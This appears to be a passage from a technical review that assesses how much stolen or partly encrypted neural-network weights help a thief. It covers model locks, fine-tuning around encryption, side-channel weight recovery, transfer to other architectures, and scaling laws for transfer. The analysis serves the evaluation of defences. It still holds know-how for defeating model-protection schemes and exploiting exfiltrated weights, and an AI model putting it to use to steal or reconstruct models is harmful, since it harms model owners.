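Pan and colleagues' results have the same weakness. Their VGG-16 network has about 14.8 million weights. When they encrypted only the 1,792 in the first layer, the thief had exact values for all the others but reached only 30.1% with 500 pictures. In the *TEESlice* experiments on CIFAR-10, a thief who had fewer than 500 pictures and lacked the first four layers replaced those layers with public weights and reached 93.9% on one network. That thief had other advantages, but a difference of more than 60 points needs further explanation.

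The encrypted values probably make the stolen weights a poor starting point for training. Trained weights in a large layer are typically a few hundredths in size, and the encryption shifts each by up to 1, which is far larger. The encrypted layer then sends very large signals into the intact layers after it, and training from that state may destroy what those layers had learned. Replacing the encrypted layer with fresh weights before training would avoid this.

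A test on handwritten digits supports this explanation. Pan and colleagues encrypted one layer at a time in a five-layer network and gave the thief 600 digits. The table shows the network's scores before and after further training. With the right key, the network scored 99.3%.

| Encrypted layer | Encrypted weights | Before training | After training on 600 digits | After training on 6,000 digits |
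|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | 32.2% | 93.9% | 98.8% |
| Second | 18,496 | 12.2% | 92.2% | 97.5% |
| Third | 73,856 | 12.1% | 87.3% | 96.6% |
| Fourth | 147,584 | 13.1% | 85.2% | 96.2% |
| Last | 1,290 | 10.1% | 81.2% | 96.0% |

Encrypting the last layer did the most harm, although it has few weights and the four layers before it were intact. Given good features for digits, 600 examples should be plenty to train a small new last layer. Yet even with 6,000 digits, the thief's 96.04% was almost identical to the 96.02% that Pan and colleagues report when every layer was encrypted. The four intact layers apparently didn't help this thief, probably because of how the thief trained more than because of what the layers contained.

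### Blocking use and removing the head start

A lock can stop a thief from running a network and still leave the weights valuable as a starting point. Measuring the second effect takes three networks trained on the same few examples: one from the locked weights, one from the same weights without the lock, and one from random weights. If their accuracies are F, U and S, the share of the head start that survives the lock is

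(F − S) / (U − S)

Suppose a network reaches 60% accuracy after training from random weights, 90% from the unlocked weights and 75% from the locked weights. The lock has then removed half of the head start, even if the locked network did no better than guessing before training. If the locked weights also reach only 60%, the lock has removed all of it. If they reach less than 60%, the thief would do better starting from random weights.

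*A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* comes closest to this measurement. It took networks trained on either scrambled or ordinary CIFAR-100 pictures and trained them further on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. Each lock scrambles the pictures in up to three ways.

| Starting point | Only the last layer trained | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| No lock | 72.9% | 90.6% |
| Moved pixels | 44.1% | 83.5% |
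| Inverted pixels | 36.7% | 83.5% |
| Encrypted pixels | 52.3% | 86.2% |
| Moved and inverted | 37.7% | 82.4% |
| Moved and encrypted | 37.0% | 79.7% |
| All three | 26.5% | 71.1% |

When only the last layer could change, the network had to rely on the features it already had. The locked networks scored well above the 10% expected from guessing, so some of their features also worked on unscrambled pictures. Training all the layers narrowed the gap with the unlocked network to between 4 and 20 points. The experiment didn't include a randomly initialized network given the same short training, so it can't show how much of the head start survived. It also apparently used the whole CIFAR-10 training set. An unprotected network trained from scratch on that set for longer reached 95.5%, so a thief with that much data wouldn't need any of these weights. Repeating the test with 500 pictures would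 be far more informative.

How well a lock blocks use is also a poor guide to how well it resists retraining. Before any retraining, moving and encrypting pixels together seemed a stronger lock than either alone. With a wrong key, the network scored 12.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 20.2% for moving alone and 18.4% for encrypting alone. After retraining on 1,000 pictures, the combined lock was the weakest, giving the thief 55.1%, compared with 46.7% for moving and 40.5% for encrypting. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, where the combined lock gave 29.8% and the single ones 12.3% and 9.6%.

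The position of the lock also seems to matter. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps* (2021) scrambles the signals between layers instead of the picture. Fine-tuning on 100 to 1,000 pictures left the network less accurate than it was with the right key, except when the lock was at the third or fourth layer. The layers before such a lock still receive ordinary pictures and work normally, so the thief has less to relearn. A lock at the first convolution resisted fine-tuning best.

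Some owners train the network to fail without the key. *Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes EdgePro, which replaces the outputs of a few neurons with secret constants. EdgePro trains the network on correct labels when these constants are in place and on random wrong labels when they are not. Chen, Zheng and colleagues report that the network resists fine-tuning. But the same weights have to produce right answers for authorised users, so the useful features must be somewhere in the network. SCCH's *Hardware-Dependent Encryption for AI Models* (2024), which describes a similar protection for AI models in production machines, names fine-tuning of partly encrypted models as a major threat.

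Ordinary training can also fail to use much of the information in stolen weights. A thief with an HPNN file has everything except one sign for each protected neuron, yet fine-tuning from a wrong key took longer than training from scratch, even though anyone who obtains the key can still use the information. For locks on the inputs, *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* tested a thief who used labelled pictures to estimate the key instead of training the network. On CIFAR-10, the estimated keys gave 25.7% accuracy against moved pixels and 37.4% against inverted pixels. Against encrypted pixels, the estimated key gave 81.0% without any change to the weights, compared with 92.3% for the real key.

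## When the copy has the same or a different architecture

In nearly every experiment on stolen weights, the copy has the same architecture as the target. A thief may want a different one, such as a smaller network that runs on a cheaper chip, and research on the lawful reuse of weights shows that the weights can still help. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Initializing Models with Larger Ones*, filled a small image network with less than a quarter of a larger network's weights and trained it on a few thousand photographs of cats and dogs. The small network named the breed correctly 68.6% of the time, compared with 25.0% when it started from random weights.

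Another small network of about the same size but with a different architecture reached 72.9% when trained from random weights. On these photographs, choosing a better architecture helped more than starting from the borrowed weights.

### Each number needs a place

Siyadatzadeh and colleagues use the same architecture for the surrogate, the target and the copy, so every weight that P2W estimates has a place in the copy. If the architectures differ, some estimated weights have no place in the copy, and the copy has some weights that P2W did not estimate. The table shows what happens to P2W's 17,921-weight diabetes network when the copy differs in one respect.

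| Change in the copy | Effect on the stolen weights |
|---|---|
| Three outputs instead of one | The 65 output weights no longer fit, and the new output layer needs 195 |
| 19 inputs instead of 9 | The first layer has 1,280 weights but now needs 2,560 |
| Second hidden layer half as wide | 6,176 weights in two layers have no place |
| Third hidden layer removed | 4,160 weights have no place, and the next layer receives signals it was not trained on |

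A different number of classes is the easiest mismatch to fix. The thief replaces the output layer with a new one that has random weights and trains it. The earlier layers remain usable. This is routine in transfer learning, where the new task usually has different classes.

The effect of changing the input size depends on the type of layer. In a fully connected network, each first-layer weight belongs to one measurement, such as blood pressure, and is useless for another. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights at every position in a picture, so it needs no new weights for a larger picture.

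Changes in width and depth do more harm because they disturb layers in the middle of the network. A different layer type can be the hardest mismatch to notice, because the copied weights may fit the new layer perfectly even though it uses them in a different calculation.

### Selecting part of a larger network

Xu, Chen and colleagues call their method weight selection. If the small network has n layers, the method takes the first n layers of the larger network and matches each component with its counterpart in the small one. It then keeps evenly spaced rows and columns of the larger network's weights. For example, to fill a 2 × 3 grid of weights from a 4 × 6 grid, it keeps rows 1 and 3 and columns 1, 3 and 5.

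The experiments covered a small transformer and a small convolutional network, each with about 5 million weights. The transformer took its starting weights from a transformer with 22 million weights, and the convolutional network took its starting weights from a convolutional network with 28 million. Both larger networks had been trained on ImageNet-21K, a much bigger collection than the usual ImageNet. The table gives test accuracy on six of the datasets, with the size of each standard training set.

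| Dataset | Training pictures | Transformer, random | Transformer, selected | Convolutional, random | Convolutional, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 1,020 | 62.4% | 81.9% | 80.3% | 94.5% |
| Pets | 3,680 | 25.0% | 68.6% | 72.9% | 87.3% |
| STL-10 | 5,000 | 61.5% | 83.4% | 81.4% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 72.3% | 81.4% | 81.4% | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 92.4% | 97.0% | 96.6% | 97.4% |
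| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 73.9% | 75.6% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

The gains on the three smallest datasets are large, even though Xu, Chen and colleagues tuned the training settings for the random start and reused them for the selected weights. But on every dataset, the convolutional network trained from random weights either beat the transformer with selected weights or came within about two points of it. Transformers are hard to train on few pictures, so a better start has more room to help.

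An ordinary pre-trained network of the right size would have worked as well on CIFAR-100. The small transformer, when trained on ordinary ImageNet for 60 epochs and then on CIFAR-100, matched the score it reached when it started from selected weights.

Selection works better when the two networks are closer in size. On CIFAR-100, the small transformer reached 81.4% accuracy with weights from a network of 22 million weights, 77.6% from one of 86 million and 76.9% from one of 307 million. Even starting from the largest network, which meant keeping less than 2% of its weights, gave accuracy more than four points higher than starting from random weights.

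Using the first layers also worked slightly better than using evenly spaced ones. A six-layer transformer scored 77.6% when it started from the first six layers of the larger network, 76.7% from every other layer and 69.6% from random weights. A thief who uses power analysis recovers the early layers first, and could build a shallower copy from them instead of inventing the missing layers. Nobody seems to have tested this with stolen weights.

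A thief with a complete, working target can also train a smaller copy on the target's outputs. In one CIFAR-100 test, matching the larger network's internal features raised the small transformer's accuracy from 72.3% to 78.4%. Starting from weights selected from the larger network gave 81.4% on its own and 83.9% combined with feature matching, so both methods contributed.

Results with language models are less consistent. *Where to Begin* (2025) searched a larger language model for a good sub-network to start from, and reports that this made training a small model up to 9.2 times faster. *Chain-based Distillation for Effective Initialization of Variable-Sized Small Language Models* (2026) tried two methods from work on image networks, which reuse selected layers, and found that they gave language models a worse start than random weights. It attributes this to the source model being much larger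 than the small one. The search in *Where to Begin* tests candidates before choosing one, which may be why it avoided such bad starts.

When a model is transferred to a different architecture, some of the gain may not depend on what the original model learned. *Transferring Architecture as an Optimization Prior* (2026) first trained shallow networks to resemble deeper ones that still had random weights, and then trained them on the real task. This improved their results, even when the first stage used only random noise as input. An experiment that transfers stolen weights to a different architecture therefore needs a control that repeats the transfer from an untrained network with the stolen model's architecture.

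### Neurons have to line up across layers

A network built from a selection of the stolen weights works much better if the selection keeps whole neurons. Suppose neuron 4 in one layer detects vertical edges. The next layer multiplies that neuron's output by the fourth column of its weights, so a thief who keeps neuron 4 also needs to keep that column. The requirement is stricter in many modern networks, where all the layers add their results to one shared list of numbers, so the thief has to keep the same positions in the list in every layer.

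Xu, Chen and colleagues tested this by choosing positions at random. When they used the same positions in every grid of weights, the small transformer reached 81.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100. When they chose new positions for each grid, it reached 77.4%, so breaking the alignment removed almost half of the gain over random weights. The rest of the gain may come partly from the typical sizes of the weights, which a random choice preserves.

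For the convolutional network, misaligned weights scored 82.8%, the same as Xavier initialisation, a standard random start. Aligned weights scored only about one point higher in the same test. The gain looks more than twice as large when measured against the network's usual random start, which scored 81.4%.

Brown and colleagues encountered the alignment problem while testing a defence against thieves who smuggle out a language model piece by piece. The defence regularly transforms the weights without changing the model's answers. In an attention layer, where tokens gather information from one another, two grids of weights produce a "query" and a "key" for each token. The layer multiplies one token's query by another's key, number by number, and adds the products to score how much the first token should draw on the second.

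The query (1, 2) and the key (3, 0) have a score of 3. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (−2, 1) and (0, 3), and the score is still 3, but the old query with the new key gives 6. Query and key weights therefore work together only if they come from the same session.

The thief can get around this by converting each stolen piece to a standard form that is the same in every session, but the converted weights then no longer match the layers around them. To test how hard this mismatch is to repair, Brown and colleagues converted the query and key weights of one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B and put them into the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. They added matrices to bridge the difference in width and trained only those matrices. The layer became useful again within tens of training steps, and the model's score on the MMLU exam recovered.

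They also converted every layer of the 1.5B model and tried to retrain the whole model at once, which was much harder. This is probably because a single converted layer sits among intact ones. The numbers it receives still have their usual meanings, so training only has to find a translation into and out of the converted form. When every layer has changed, there is no fixed representation to translate to, and the right correction for one layer depends on the corrections in all the others.

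This is encouraging for a thief who can insert recovered layers one by one into a working model. But the experiment covers only the query and key weights of one layer, which determine which tokens the layer draws on. The other layers of the 0.5B model were intact, and a transformer can often still work with one poor layer because the shared list of numbers carries signals past it. Inserting random query and key weights in the same way would show how much of the recovery came from the stolen layer. Brown and colleagues also propose moving the repaired layer back into the larger model, but they didn't carry out that step.

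Another approach is to train a separate network to translate weights from one architecture to another. The problem is again that neurons have no fixed order, so the stolen weights don't determine the order of the copy's neurons. *CrossGMN* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) solves this by giving the translator random initial weights for the smaller network along with the trained weights of the larger one. The translator then adjusts the random weights without changing the order of the neurons.

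The experiments mainly used tiny networks that each store one image or 3D shape. In the best case, the translator replaced two hidden layers of 32 neurons with a single layer of 16. The smaller network then typically learned to match the larger one almost nine times faster than it did from the best starting weights produced by pruning. In 13% of cases, though, it failed to match the larger network within the allowed training. A thief would need a collection of trained networks to train the translator, and the experiments measured training speed, not how much data a copy needs.

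### Growing a small network

A thief may want the copy to be larger than the target, perhaps to learn an additional task. The classic way to widen a layer is to duplicate its neurons and divide their outgoing weights among the duplicates. If a neuron has an outgoing weight of 6, two duplicates with outgoing weights of 3 each produce the same result. The larger network therefore starts with the same abilities as the smaller one, but the duplicates receive the same updates in training and stay identical unless something makes them differ.

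Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, tested a simpler method that doesn't preserve the small network's abilities:

new weights = 0.4 × (old weights, padded with zeros) + random noise

Shrinking the old weights keeps them from dominating, and the noise lets the added neurons learn different things. Language models with up to 1.2 billion weights trained faster from this start than from random weights or duplicated neurons. A damaged starting point can therefore be better than a working one, at least in a larger network with plenty of training text.

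Doubling the number of weights was the most reliable choice, but growing the model beyond some larger factor gave no advantage over training from scratch. Mallik and colleagues suggest that the old weights become too small a part of the new network to have much effect on its training. The gains were clearest with fewer than 20 tokens of training text per weight and shrank with more text.

Those budgets are still large for a thief. The smallest was 10 tokens per weight, while Brown and colleagues repaired their compressed 1.5-billion-weight model with less than one token per weight. With so little text, preserving the original abilities may matter more. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) found that exact copying worked best in short training runs, although another method could do better in longer ones. Neither study tests growth on the few hundred or few thousand labelled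 examples that a thief of a small classifier might have.

Adding layers usually does more immediate harm than widening existing ones. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) found that accuracy dropped more after adding depth than after adding width. But the drop can be temporary. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a large language model built by stacking copies of a half-size model's layers. In the developers' tests, the loss of such models rose at first, then fell faster than that of models started from random weights and ended lower.

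### Converting one layer type into another

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference*, tested what remains useful from a copied model when the layer type changes. Each block of an image transformer has an attention part, which combines information across patches of the picture, and a small fully connected network, the MLP, which processes each patch separately. The team replaced standard attention with linear attention, which needs less computation, and kept the rest of the block.

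In several of these designs, the old attention weights fit the new layer exactly, but the layer uses them differently. Suppose a patch gives two others the scores 1 and 3. Standard attention applies an exponential function to the scores before comparing them, so the patches get 12% and 88% of its attention. A linear version that compares the scores directly gives them 25% and 75%. Weights trained with the exponential therefore produce the wrong mixture without it.

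The table shows ImageNet accuracy for one linear design. The target is the original transformer, and "distillation" means the copy also learned to match the outputs of the target's attention layers.

| Weights copied | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed | Accuracy with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random start) | 76.5% | 0% | 79.4% |
| Attention only | 75.6% | −17% | 79.9% |
| MLPs only | 80.2% | 70% | 81.4% |
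| All | 80.8% | 81% | 82.0% |
| Target | 81.8% | 100% | – |

Copied attention weights were slightly worse than random ones, and the copied MLPs provided most of the benefit. Attention weights lose their value when the calculation around them changes, but they help when the new model keeps standard attention. Weight selection does keep it, and Xu, Chen and colleagues' small transformer lost about four points on CIFAR-100 without the copied attention weights.

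These copies trained on all of ImageNet, so the table is weak evidence about a thief with limited data. Qin and colleagues found the same pattern on the Flowers and Pets datasets, where copying the MLPs raised accuracy far above the random start, but copying only the attention weights sometimes lowered it by a wide margin. Distillation on top of copied attention also recovered less on Flowers than on the other datasets, probably because 1,020 pictures are too few to relearn what the MLPs contain. The target's attention outputs can't replace the MLPs, so a thief with few pictures has more reason to copy them.

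Other conversions avoid the initial damage by making the new layer imitate the old one before the main training. *Attention to Mamba* (2026) replaces standard attention with Mamba, a layer type that reads a sequence step by step. The method first trains a linear attention layer as an intermediate, then sets the Mamba layer's weights so that its output initially matches that layer's. Converting an ordinary layer into a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only some of several parallel parts, can be even easier because the parts can start as pieces of the old layer. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a Qwen model with 1.8 billion weights that was converted this way. The result was about as good as an ordinary model with 7 billion weights and cost about a quarter as much to train.

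### How the target's own design matters

The target's architecture affects both how much a thief can recover and how useful it is afterwards. Convolutional weights are better for the thief in both respects. The chip uses each one at many positions in a picture, so a thief who measures the chip's power use can choose the position where the weight's inputs vary most. With 40,000 noise-free traces, Qaiss and colleagues extracted a working VGG-11 when they chose positions this way, but failed when they used a fixed position for each weight. A fully connected weight is used only once per picture, so the thief can't choose a position. It is also tied to one particular input, which makes it harder to reuse when the inputs change.

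Comparing the number of traces needed for each network doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the networks that Qaiss and colleagues compared also differ in how many products each sum contains, with at most 1,152 in the small classifier and 4,608 in VGG-11. Longer sums lose more information to rounding, so VGG-11 could be harder to copy for that reason alone. ResNet-18 has sums as long as VGG-11's, but it also has connections that skip layers, so comparing those two networks doesn't isolate depth either. Later layers of the same network also need more traces, which is better evidence that depth matters, although those layers often have longer sums too.

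Comparisons of how much stolen weights help also vary more than one thing at a time. P2W uses its larger network only for the sleep task, which also has more records and a third class. In the *DeepSteal* experiments, VGG-11 gained less from its top bits than ResNet-18 did, but it was also much larger.

Tests with lawfully obtained weights suggest that a network's architecture can determine whether starting from trained weights helps or hurts. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) trained four networks on CIFAR-10, starting either from random weights or from weights trained on handwritten digits.

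| Network | From random weights | Change when starting from digit weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.44% | −0.97 points |
| FlyVision, based on the fruit fly's visual system | 78.03% | −0.41 points |
| LeNet, a small convolutional network | 70.87% | +1.84 points |
| Fully connected network | 52.60% | +1.10 points |

The changes are small, and those for FlyVision and the fully connected network could be due to chance. The networks also differ in depth, size and layer type. To isolate depth, an experimenter could train two convolutional networks on the same pictures, one deep and narrow and the other shallow and wide, with the same number of weights. Damaging both sets of weights equally and retraining each network on the same few examples would show which design gives a thief the better starting point.

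## How more data and other starting points reduce the advantage

A thief can often make up for missing weights by collecting more examples or by starting from a public model. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 that started from public ImageNet weights reached about 89% accuracy with 5,000 pictures labeled by the target. DeepSteal's ResNet-18 reached almost the same accuracy with 4,096 pictures and the first bit of about 90% of the target's weights. Stolen weights should therefore help most when examples are scarce and no public model suits the task.

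Experiments with stolen weights rarely vary the amount of data much. The best evidence on its effect comes from experiments with intact, lawfully obtained weights, so applying that evidence to damaged stolen weights is an inference.

### A law for the value of trained weights

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, expressed the value of trained weights as an amount of data. They trained language models of many sizes to predict Python code, starting some from random weights and others from weights trained on ordinary text. For each model that started from text, they worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed from scratch to reach the same loss. When data were scarce, the answer followed a simple law:

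D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters. N is the number of weights, excluding the tables that represent words and their positions. D_T, the "effective data transferred", is the amount of extra Python that the trained weights replaced. The exponents α and β determine how fast D_T grows with D_F and N, and k sets the overall scale. For models first trained on text, the best fit was k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

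Suppose a model with 40 million weights is fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python (D_F). Since 300,000^0.18 is about 9.68 and 40,000,000^0.38 is about 774, D_T is 19,000 × 9.68 × 774, or roughly 142 million characters. A model trained from scratch would need these 142 million characters on top of the original 300,000, or about 480 times as much data in total. Hernandez and colleagues' chart shows D_T at about 1,000 times D_F for this case, so the law can be wrong by a factor of two even within the range of the experiments.

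Because α is far below 1, D_T grows much more slowly than the thief's own data. Ten times as much Python raises D_T by only half, and the data saving falls to less than a sixth. The table shows the law's predictions for the same model, along with those for weights trained on an equal mix of text and other programming languages (k = 210,000, α = 0.096, β = 0.38).

| Python for fine-tuning | D_T, from text | Data saving, from text | D_T, from text and code | Data saving, from text and code |
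|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 characters | 142 million | 480 | 546 million | 1,800 |
| 3 million | 215 million | 73 | 680 million | 230 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 12 | 849 million | 29 |

Weights trained on more similar data save more data, but their lead over the text-only weights shrinks as the amount of Python data grows. A stolen model has usually been trained on the task the thief wants, so intact stolen weights might save more than the law predicts for weights trained on text and code. Damage to the weights would reduce the saving, but the law can't predict by how much.

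The law covers only one architecture, the transformer, and one new task, predicting Python. It holds only while the fine-tuning set is at most a tenth of the size the model would need to get within about 1% of its best possible loss. Hernandez and colleagues used training settings from earlier work on ordinary text, and on the smallest datasets, training ended before the learning rate had reached its full value. They leave open whether the law extends to tasks with labelled examples, so it is of little use for a classifier with 45 patient records.

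### What later experiments changed

Translation models show a similar decline. Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, trained a language model with 3 billion weights on ordinary text and then on translated sentences. With 6 million tokens of English and German sentences, more of the earlier training improved the translations. With 3 billion tokens, the model did little or no better than one that had started from random weights. (The settings they describe would cover only about 20 million tokens, so the runs on the largest sets presumably lasted longer.)

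Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used a different law, taken from a study of image classification, to show how the value of trained weights depends on the new task. Barnett fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion weights from 15 stages of its original training, on five kinds of data, and fitted

loss = (A · p^−a + G) · f^−b + E

where p is the number of steps in the original training, f is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E is the loss that no amount of training could remove. A, a and b are constants. G is the "transfer gap". As p grows, A · p^−a shrinks towards zero, so G determines how much the model would still have to learn from the new examples after unlimited earlier training.

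The gap was 0.17 for mathematics papers and 2.57 for biographies of people in an invented world. With 100 examples, unlimited earlier training would leave the loss 0.13 above its minimum for the papers and 1.46 above it for the biographies. No public text contains the facts in those biographies, so no public model could have learned them. Stealing the weights of a model trained on the biographies would therefore give a thief something that public weights can't. But a small gap doesn't always mean that a model has already learned the subject. The gap for a cat's genome was only 0.55, which Barnett attributes to the sequence having little structure for a model to learn.

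With very few examples, nearly all of the copy's ability may come from the starting weights. *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (2024) adds a term for "pre-learned data", which represents what a model already knows that is useful for the new task. Adding examples barely lowers the loss while the fine-tuning set is small compared with this term. Once the set is large enough, the loss falls along the usual curve.

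Researchers disagree about whether more fine-tuning data shrinks the benefit of a better start, measured as a fall in loss or error. In Barnett's fitted law, each tenfold increase in fine-tuning examples reduces the benefit of more pre-training by 13% to 41%, depending on the data. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, instead fitted the errors of small image transformers with a sum of separate terms for pre-training data, model size and fine-tuning data. Under their formula, more pre-training data lowers the error by the same amount however many fine-tuning examples there are. Both formulas give an infinite value at zero pre-training, so neither predicts the gain over training from scratch.

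Two recent experiments that did include random starts found that the advantage of trained weights did not shrink with more data. *Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?* (2026) examined how many labelled molecules it takes for training from scratch to become competitive, and reported that where trained weights had an advantage, it stayed about the same at every dataset size. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, found that the gain from trained weights became larger and more consistent as they added labelled brain recordings.

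These results can be consistent with a data saving that shrinks as records are added, because the gain in accuracy may rise before it falls. Suppose a network trained from scratch reaches 51%, 60%, 85% and 94% accuracy with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 records, and one that starts from trained weights reaches 55%, 80%, 92% and 95%. The gain is then 4, 20, 7 and 1 points, so the advantage would grow in an experiment with 10 to 100 records and shrink in one with 1,000 to 10,000. Brain recordings are noisy and hard to classify, so Chen and colleagues' datasets may be in the range where the gain is still rising.

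Pre-training a model on more data doesn't necessarily make it more useful to a thief with little data. *Pre-Training for Simulation-Based Science* (2026) tested models that classify the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions, using pre-training sets of 100,000 to 100 million examples. With 10,000 labelled examples for the final task, larger pre-training sets made essentially no difference for most kinds of pre-training. With all the labelled examples, they nearly always helped.

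### When random starts catch up

In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) found that standard object detectors trained from random weights did as well as those that started from ImageNet weights, provided they trained for longer. They trained the detectors on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled outlines of the objects in them, and the result held even with 10% of the training pictures. Until then, many researchers had assumed that a good detector had to start from ImageNet weights. He and colleagues concluded that these weights speed up early training but don't necessarily improve the final accuracy.

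A tenth of COCO is still about 10,000 pictures, many with several labelled objects, so the result is weak evidence about how a thief with a few hundred examples would fare. A model can also match one that started from ImageNet weights and still fall short of one that started from other trained weights. *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022), a survey, describes earlier work in which weights trained on 300 million pictures improved COCO results significantly compared with ImageNet weights. Weights trained on another very large collection, from Instagram, brought at most marginal improvements.

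Training for longer can also reduce the advantage of trained weights in language models. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) found that models that started from trained weights could improve faster as the datasets grew, but that this lead shrank with more training on the new task. An experiment that stops early may therefore overstate what a thief gains from stolen weights.

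On some tasks, longer training doesn't help a model that starts from random weights. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) first trained a model on several annotation tasks and then on a new one that involved matching shapes. The model reached 69.5% accuracy after 1,000 steps on the new task and 77.7% after 5,000. The same network, trained from random weights, scored 0% at both points. In such a case, all of a thief's accuracy on the new task would come from the stolen weights, unless different training settings could make the network learn from random weights.

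The closest evidence on damaged weights comes from Xu and colleagues' work on pruned language models, whose advantage over models starting from random weights shrank to less than a point after training on 500 billion tokens. A thief who could afford that much training would have little reason to steal the weights.

### When a trained start does harm

Trained weights can be worse than random ones when the thief has a small model and a lot of data. In experiments by Hernandez and colleagues, models with a million weights predicted Python better from a random start than after training on text, once they had more than 100 million characters of Python. Small models first trained on text didn't catch up even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model of their size could use well. The researchers call this "ossification", as if the earlier training had hardened the weights. They didn't try to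 fix it with better tuning, and they expect that large models might behave differently.

Weights from a poorly matched task can do harm with less data than this. Isik and colleagues trained a model only on English text and then taught it to translate English into French. With 42 million or 210 million tokens of translated sentences, the translations sometimes got worse with more English training. The loss kept improving, so a thief who watched only the loss would have missed the problem.

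Even weights trained on the same task can be a poor starting point. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019), Ash and Adams trained a ResNet on part of CIFAR-10 until it stopped improving, then trained it on the whole dataset. It classified new pictures less accurately than a ResNet trained on the whole dataset from random weights. This difference was smaller when the first part was larger. Shrinking all the weights and adding a little random noise before training on the whole dataset removed the difference. Mallik and colleagues later used a similar step to enlarge language models.

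Ash and Adams trained their network on a small dataset first and a larger one afterwards. A thief with limited data does the reverse, because the owner has usually trained the stolen network on far more data than the thief has. Starting from random weights would avoid the harm from warm-starting, but it would also discard what the network learned from the owner's larger dataset.

Very long original training can make language models harder to fine-tune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared stages of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. The original model kept improving as it trained on more text, but after they taught it to follow instructions, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. They found no such decline in a related model with 7 billion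 weights. *EvoLM* (2025) reports that the benefits of general training levelled off at roughly 80 to 160 tokens per weight, and that further training could lower results on some specialised tasks.

These losses are relative to an earlier version of the same model. A model trained from random weights on the thief's data would be far worse than either version. A thief who could choose might prefer the earlier version, but would still gain from the later one.

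The explanation that Springer and colleagues propose matters more for theft. They trained small language models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. For the same amount of noise, the models that had trained for longer lost more of their ability to predict text. With enough noise, they became worse at it than models that had trained for less time. Errors in stolen weights act like this noise, so errors of the same size might do more damage to a stolen copy of a heavily trained model. But Springer and colleagues measured the damage immediately after adding the noise, and further training might repair much of it.

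### Public weights and the target's answers

An attacker who can query the target can train a copy on its outputs without stealing any weights, but the copy's starting point also matters. With 10,000 queries, Zhang and colleagues almost matched an image classifier when they started from public ImageNet weights, but fell far short when they started from random ones. They also attacked a classifier trained on ImageNet itself, with 84.5% accuracy. Copies that started from random weights reached only 18.1% to 23.6% with 100,000 queries, but one reached 77.8% with a million, almost as many images as the ImageNet training set contains.

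Public weights may have been unusually helpful in the first of these tests. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) point out in *Attackers Can Do Better* that the data used to train the public weights overlapped with the target's own training data. They avoid this overlap by using targets trained on CIFAR-10, although one of the three targets had also started from ImageNet weights.

Oliynyk and colleagues' results can be roughly compared with those of Rakin and colleagues' DeepSteal, because both used a ResNet-18 as the copy. The table gives DeepSteal's results for random weights and stolen bits, and Oliynyk and colleagues' results for public weights, with ranges across the three targets.

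| Starting point of the ResNet-18 copy | Labelled pictures | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 4,096 | 72.7% | 74.3% |
| First bit of about 90% of the target's weights | 4,096 | 88.7% | 91.6% |
| Public ImageNet weights | 1,000 | 82.2–82.6% | 81.3–82.7% |
| Public ImageNet weights | 5,000 | 88.7–89.3% | 87.4–88.9% |

Models trained from the public weights were as accurate as those trained from the stolen bits, though they used about a fifth more pictures. The targets and training settings differed, so a gap of a point or two either way would mean little. But the comparison suggests that public weights could have provided most of DeepSteal's gain in accuracy over random weights.

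The stolen bits did better on fidelity, probably because a copy learns little about the target's mistakes from the target's answers. In Oliynyk and colleagues' experiments, copies with the same architecture as the target matched its answers on 95 to 98% of the pictures it classified correctly, but repeated only 21 to 51% of its wrong answers, even after 45,000 queries. A thief who wants to know where the target fails may therefore have a reason to steal weights even if they would not make the copy more accurate.

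Oliynyk and colleagues also found that it helps to train the copy in the same way as the target. One of their copies was a small network called SimpleNet, trained from random weights. After 45,000 queries, it agreed with a ResNet-34 target that had also started from random weights on 91.4% of pictures, and with one that had started from ImageNet weights on 90.3%. When the thief had only artificial pictures, the gap was much larger, with agreement rates of 68.3% and 51.0%. With real pictures, public weights were still the better choice, since a ResNet-18 that started from them agreed with each target more often than SimpleNet did.

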